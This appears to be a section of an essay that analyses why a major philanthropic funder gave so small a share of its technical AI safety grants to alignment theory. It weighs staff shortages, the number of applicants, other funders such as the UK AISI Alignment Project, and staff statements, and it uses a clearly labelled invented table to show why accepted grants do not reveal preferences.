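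Hiring was difficult in general. In *AMA* (2023), a public question-and-answer session, staff explained that few technical people wanted to make grants when they could do more technical work instead. The technical safety roles had drawn 53 applicants by then, about half as many as the governance roles. A later search for an experienced outsider to lead the team failed, and Peter Favaloro took over in late 2024. In 2026, MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* listed two programme officers on the team. One had done research on robustness and interpretability, and the other had been a research scientist at Apollo Research, which is known for evaluations. Alignment theory isn't the listed speciality of either officer, though either may be able to judge a proof.

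If the shortage was what held theory back, theory grants should have increased as the team grew. They did increase slightly, from no identifiable purely theoretical grants in 2024 to one in 2025, the $1.65 million for complexity theory in Texas. But one grant is weak evidence, and theory's share of the $157 million total that year was still very small.

The bigger problem with this explanation is that the staff chose how to use the time they had. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she decided quickly on renewals and on people who approached her, relying on signs such as a good research record. She put most of her deeper thinking into one call for proposals, for benchmarks that test AI agents, which led to $25 million of grants. A companion call for other evidence about AI's effects added $2 million to $3 million. She conceded that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much across ten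 areas with far less effort. When staff time is scarcer than money, how staff use their time is better evidence of their priorities than the grants are. In 2023 and 2024, they spent that time on measuring what AI systems could do.

Cotra also changed how the programme chose what to fund. She told 80,000 Hours that most technical grant decisions from 2015 to 2022 had depended on whether the person was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. She wanted an explanation of which problem the research addressed, why it might succeed and what success would mean. A talented theorist can easily meet the older standard but will find the newer one much harder if their work may take decades to become useful. The change could therefore lower theory's share even if Cotra admires theory as much as her predecessors did.

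### How many good theorists there were to fund

Shortly before the 2025 call, Favaloro wrote that limited staff capacity had held back technical safety grants over the previous year or two. But he added that when Open Philanthropy looked for opportunities it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. He was writing about technical safety as a whole, so this explains a small total better than it explains a small share for theory.

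There is more specific evidence that theory had too few organisations to fund. When Resolution launched in June 2026, its founders wrote in *Resolution (fka Sequent)* that no large alignment organisation had a theoretical focus, although ARC and another group, Simplex, were expanding. A grantmaker can't easily give away tens of millions of dollars a year through groups of five or ten people, who need money mostly for salaries.

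The speed of later grants fits the idea that good applicants were the constraint. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution went from its first conversation with the funder to a confirmed grant in six weeks. Of that grant, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got initial approval for his institute 12 days after the first conversation, according to Coefficient Giving. The staff could not have checked much mathematics in that time, so they must have relied heavily on his reputation. This suggests that a shortage of staff who can judge theory hurts unknown theorists much more than famous ones.

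But the number of strong applicants depends partly on the funder's earlier choices. Several of Resolution's founders came from Timaeus, which Open Philanthropy had supported. If the funder had backed ten small theory groups in 2022, there would probably have been more large proposals by 2025. Theorists excluded by the 2021 call may also have gone into other work. A lack of applicants can therefore be a real obstacle even when it results from theory's low priority in earlier years.

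The UK's experience suggests that there was plenty of interest in alignment research by 2025. In July 2025, UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or at most 7.5% of the applications. The funded projects came from fields including mathematics, learning theory and economics. UK AISI didn't say how many of the applications were theoretical, or how many of the rejected ones were good.

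### Money from elsewhere

The Alignment Project is also the best candidate for a funder that took over theory from Open Philanthropy. It started with over £15 million and had £27 million by the time of its first awards. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that, which its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives as $7.5 million. At that exchange rate, the whole fund is worth about $36 million, close to what Open Philanthropy planned to spend on its 2025 call.

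One of the three projects that UK AISI described in detail is clearly theoretical. It uses the economics of incentives and information to model how an AI system adapts to its users, and what happens if its designers make it forget things. Another, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, is mixed. Ordinary training methods can end at many solutions, and it is hard to predict which. Silverstein and Ganguli's method should reach solutions with known probabilities, and they will test whether this lets them steer training towards the safer ones. The third project, to build an AI system designed to be safe, is mostly not theory. Open Philanthropy had earlier added Ganguli to its April 2022 bundle of grants, so at least one researcher has had money from both funders.

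The Alignment Project can't have caused the fall in theory's share, because the fund opened in July 2025, after the share had already fallen. It may affect the share in later years. If a third of the fund's money went to theory, a proportion invented for illustration, that would be about $12 million, nearly four times the total of the theoretical grants identified from Open Philanthropy in 2022–2025.

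The collapse of the FTX Foundation was the largest event among other funders in 2022. Its grantees lost their money, and Open Philanthropy put out an emergency call for them. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks. Open Philanthropy awarded ARC the same amount as the FTX grant ARC was returning. If theory's share had depended on whether others were funding it, the collapse should have pushed that share up.

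The AI companies' own spending is another difficulty for this explanation. Their safety research is mostly empirical, so a funder that wanted to avoid duplicating others' work would have moved towards theory. *AMA* does note, in an answer on technical safety, that some research suffers less from a lack of access to the newest models, but the example it gives is interpretability on very small models, not theory.

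Other private donors have also grown. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that the advisory group Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, but there is no breakdown for theory. Some of these donors take Open Philanthropy's advice. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy said that donors other than Good Ventures had supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed, and that its database generally omitted their grants. If its staff recommended a theorist to one of these donors, theory's share in the database would fall even though Open Philanthropy had helped theory get funding.

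### Why accepted grants don't reveal preferences

Luke Muehlhauser, who has led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking since about 2019, wrote that people can't tell from a refusal why someone wasn't funded, and that most of the guesses he had seen were wrong. Often the work was good, but another funder suited it better or the team had other priorities that quarter.

In a 2026 discussion of Coefficient Giving's appeal for more grantmakers, he listed reasons why a group that the funder rates highly can still be short of money. The group may want to depend less on one donor. It may have found new uses for money since its last grant, or be waiting for someone to have time to look at it. The last reason, and the only one based on a judgement about the work, is that the group's extra spending may be worthwhile but not quite good enough compared with other grants.

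His warning applies most strongly to a single refusal. Over hundreds of applications, chance timing should affect theorists and experimenters about equally, so a persistent gap would need some other explanation. But the 2016 to 2025 counts include only eight identifiable theoretical grants. With so few, one application that arrived in a busy month could change a whole year's result.

Grants depend on both what people propose and what the funder accepts. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of equal size, three of them for theory. Two very different sets of applications could have produced this result.

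| Invented case | Theory proposals funded | Empirical proposals funded | Theory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few theorists apply | 3 of 10 (30%) | 97 of 490 (20%) | 3% |
| Many theorists apply | 3 of 100 (3%) | 97 of 400 (24%) | 3% |

The public database would look the same whether theorists do better than everyone else, as in the first case, or far worse, as in the second.

The number of rejected theory proposals is therefore the most important missing figure, but it would be inconclusive without some measure of their quality. If 97 of the 100 theory proposals in the second case were hopeless, even a funder that favored theory would have rejected them. It would be most revealing to compare the best theory proposals the funder rejected with the weakest experiments it funded. If a reviewer who understood both kinds of work usually preferred the rejected theory, the funder was holding theory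 to a higher standard.

Even this would miss people who never applied. A theorist who reads that a call is only for work on deep learning systems, or that conceptual proposals face a high bar, may reasonably not apply. Renewals and projects that staff start themselves also don't come from open applications.

Coefficient Giving must have much of this information. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, which announced the 2025 call, describes the call as partly an experiment to find out how much demand there was for funding. A count of expressions of interest and awards in each of the 21 areas would settle much of the argument without naming anyone who was turned down.

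### Did the funder change its mind?

The strongest evidence that Open Philanthropy gave theory a lower priority comes from its staff's statements. After 2021, people in different roles kept giving similar reasons for preferring experiments. The 2021 call excluded work unconnected to deep learning. Two years later, Cotra listed four kinds of question that might redirect the programme's money. They concerned interpretability, deliberately misaligned test models, attacks on AI systems and assistance games. Assistance games are mathematical models, closely associated with CHAI, of a machine that is unsure what its user wants. Even about these, she asked whether they could inspire *empirical* research that would help with language models.

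Cotra also said in *AMA* that well over half the value of the projects funded in 2023 would probably come from evidence of dangerous capabilities and from demonstrations that ordinary training can produce misaligned models. Both normally require experiments. She was describing projects she had chosen, so this doesn't show what she thought of the theory she hadn't funded. But someone who thought theory was the most promising approach would be unlikely to end up with that portfolio.

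In Open Philanthropy's review of 2024, Berger wrote that the organisation had expanded technical safety funding too slowly, partly because it couldn't make senior hires and partly because its earlier technical grants had been disappointing. He expected better returns because AI systems were becoming capable enough for researchers to test specific predictions about the risks. Berger didn't say he was disappointed with theory in particular. MIRI and CHAI had received a large part of the earlier money, which suggests he may have been, but OpenAI had received almost half of the money in the largest early grants.

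The best evidence that the funder did not change its view of theory is that it kept paying for theory when it found theorists it trusted. It supported ARC in 2022, named alignment theory as one possible speciality for a new grantmaker in 2023, and asked for theories of how networks learn in 2025. In 2026 it helped start an institute for mathematicians and made its largest AI safety grant ever to Resolution, which does both theory and experiments. If even a tenth of Resolution's guaranteed $108 million pays for theory, that $10.8 million would be over three times the total of the theoretical grants identified for 2022–2025. It would still be only about 1% of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit that year to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding.

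These two cases can be reconciled, because experiments can become more attractive without theory becoming less so. Suppose a grantmaker would rate the best theory proposals 5 out of 10 in both 2017 and 2023, while the best experiments go from 4 to 8. She now spends her limited time on experiments, so theory has a lower priority even though her opinion of it hasn't changed. Most of what staff wrote between 2021 and 2025 fits this pattern. The stronger claim that they came to value theory itself less is well supported only for agent foundations and similar conceptual work, where Open Philanthropy set a high bar in its 2025 call and cited poor tractability as one reason.

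The 2026 grants are weaker evidence about the earlier years than they seem. In *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the founders argued that theory had only recently become promising, because AI models could now do useful mathematics and coding agents could run many of the experiments needed to check the theory. If that argument persuaded the funder, its enthusiasm for theory in 2026 was new, and the grants don't show that it would have funded more theory in 2023 with enough staff.
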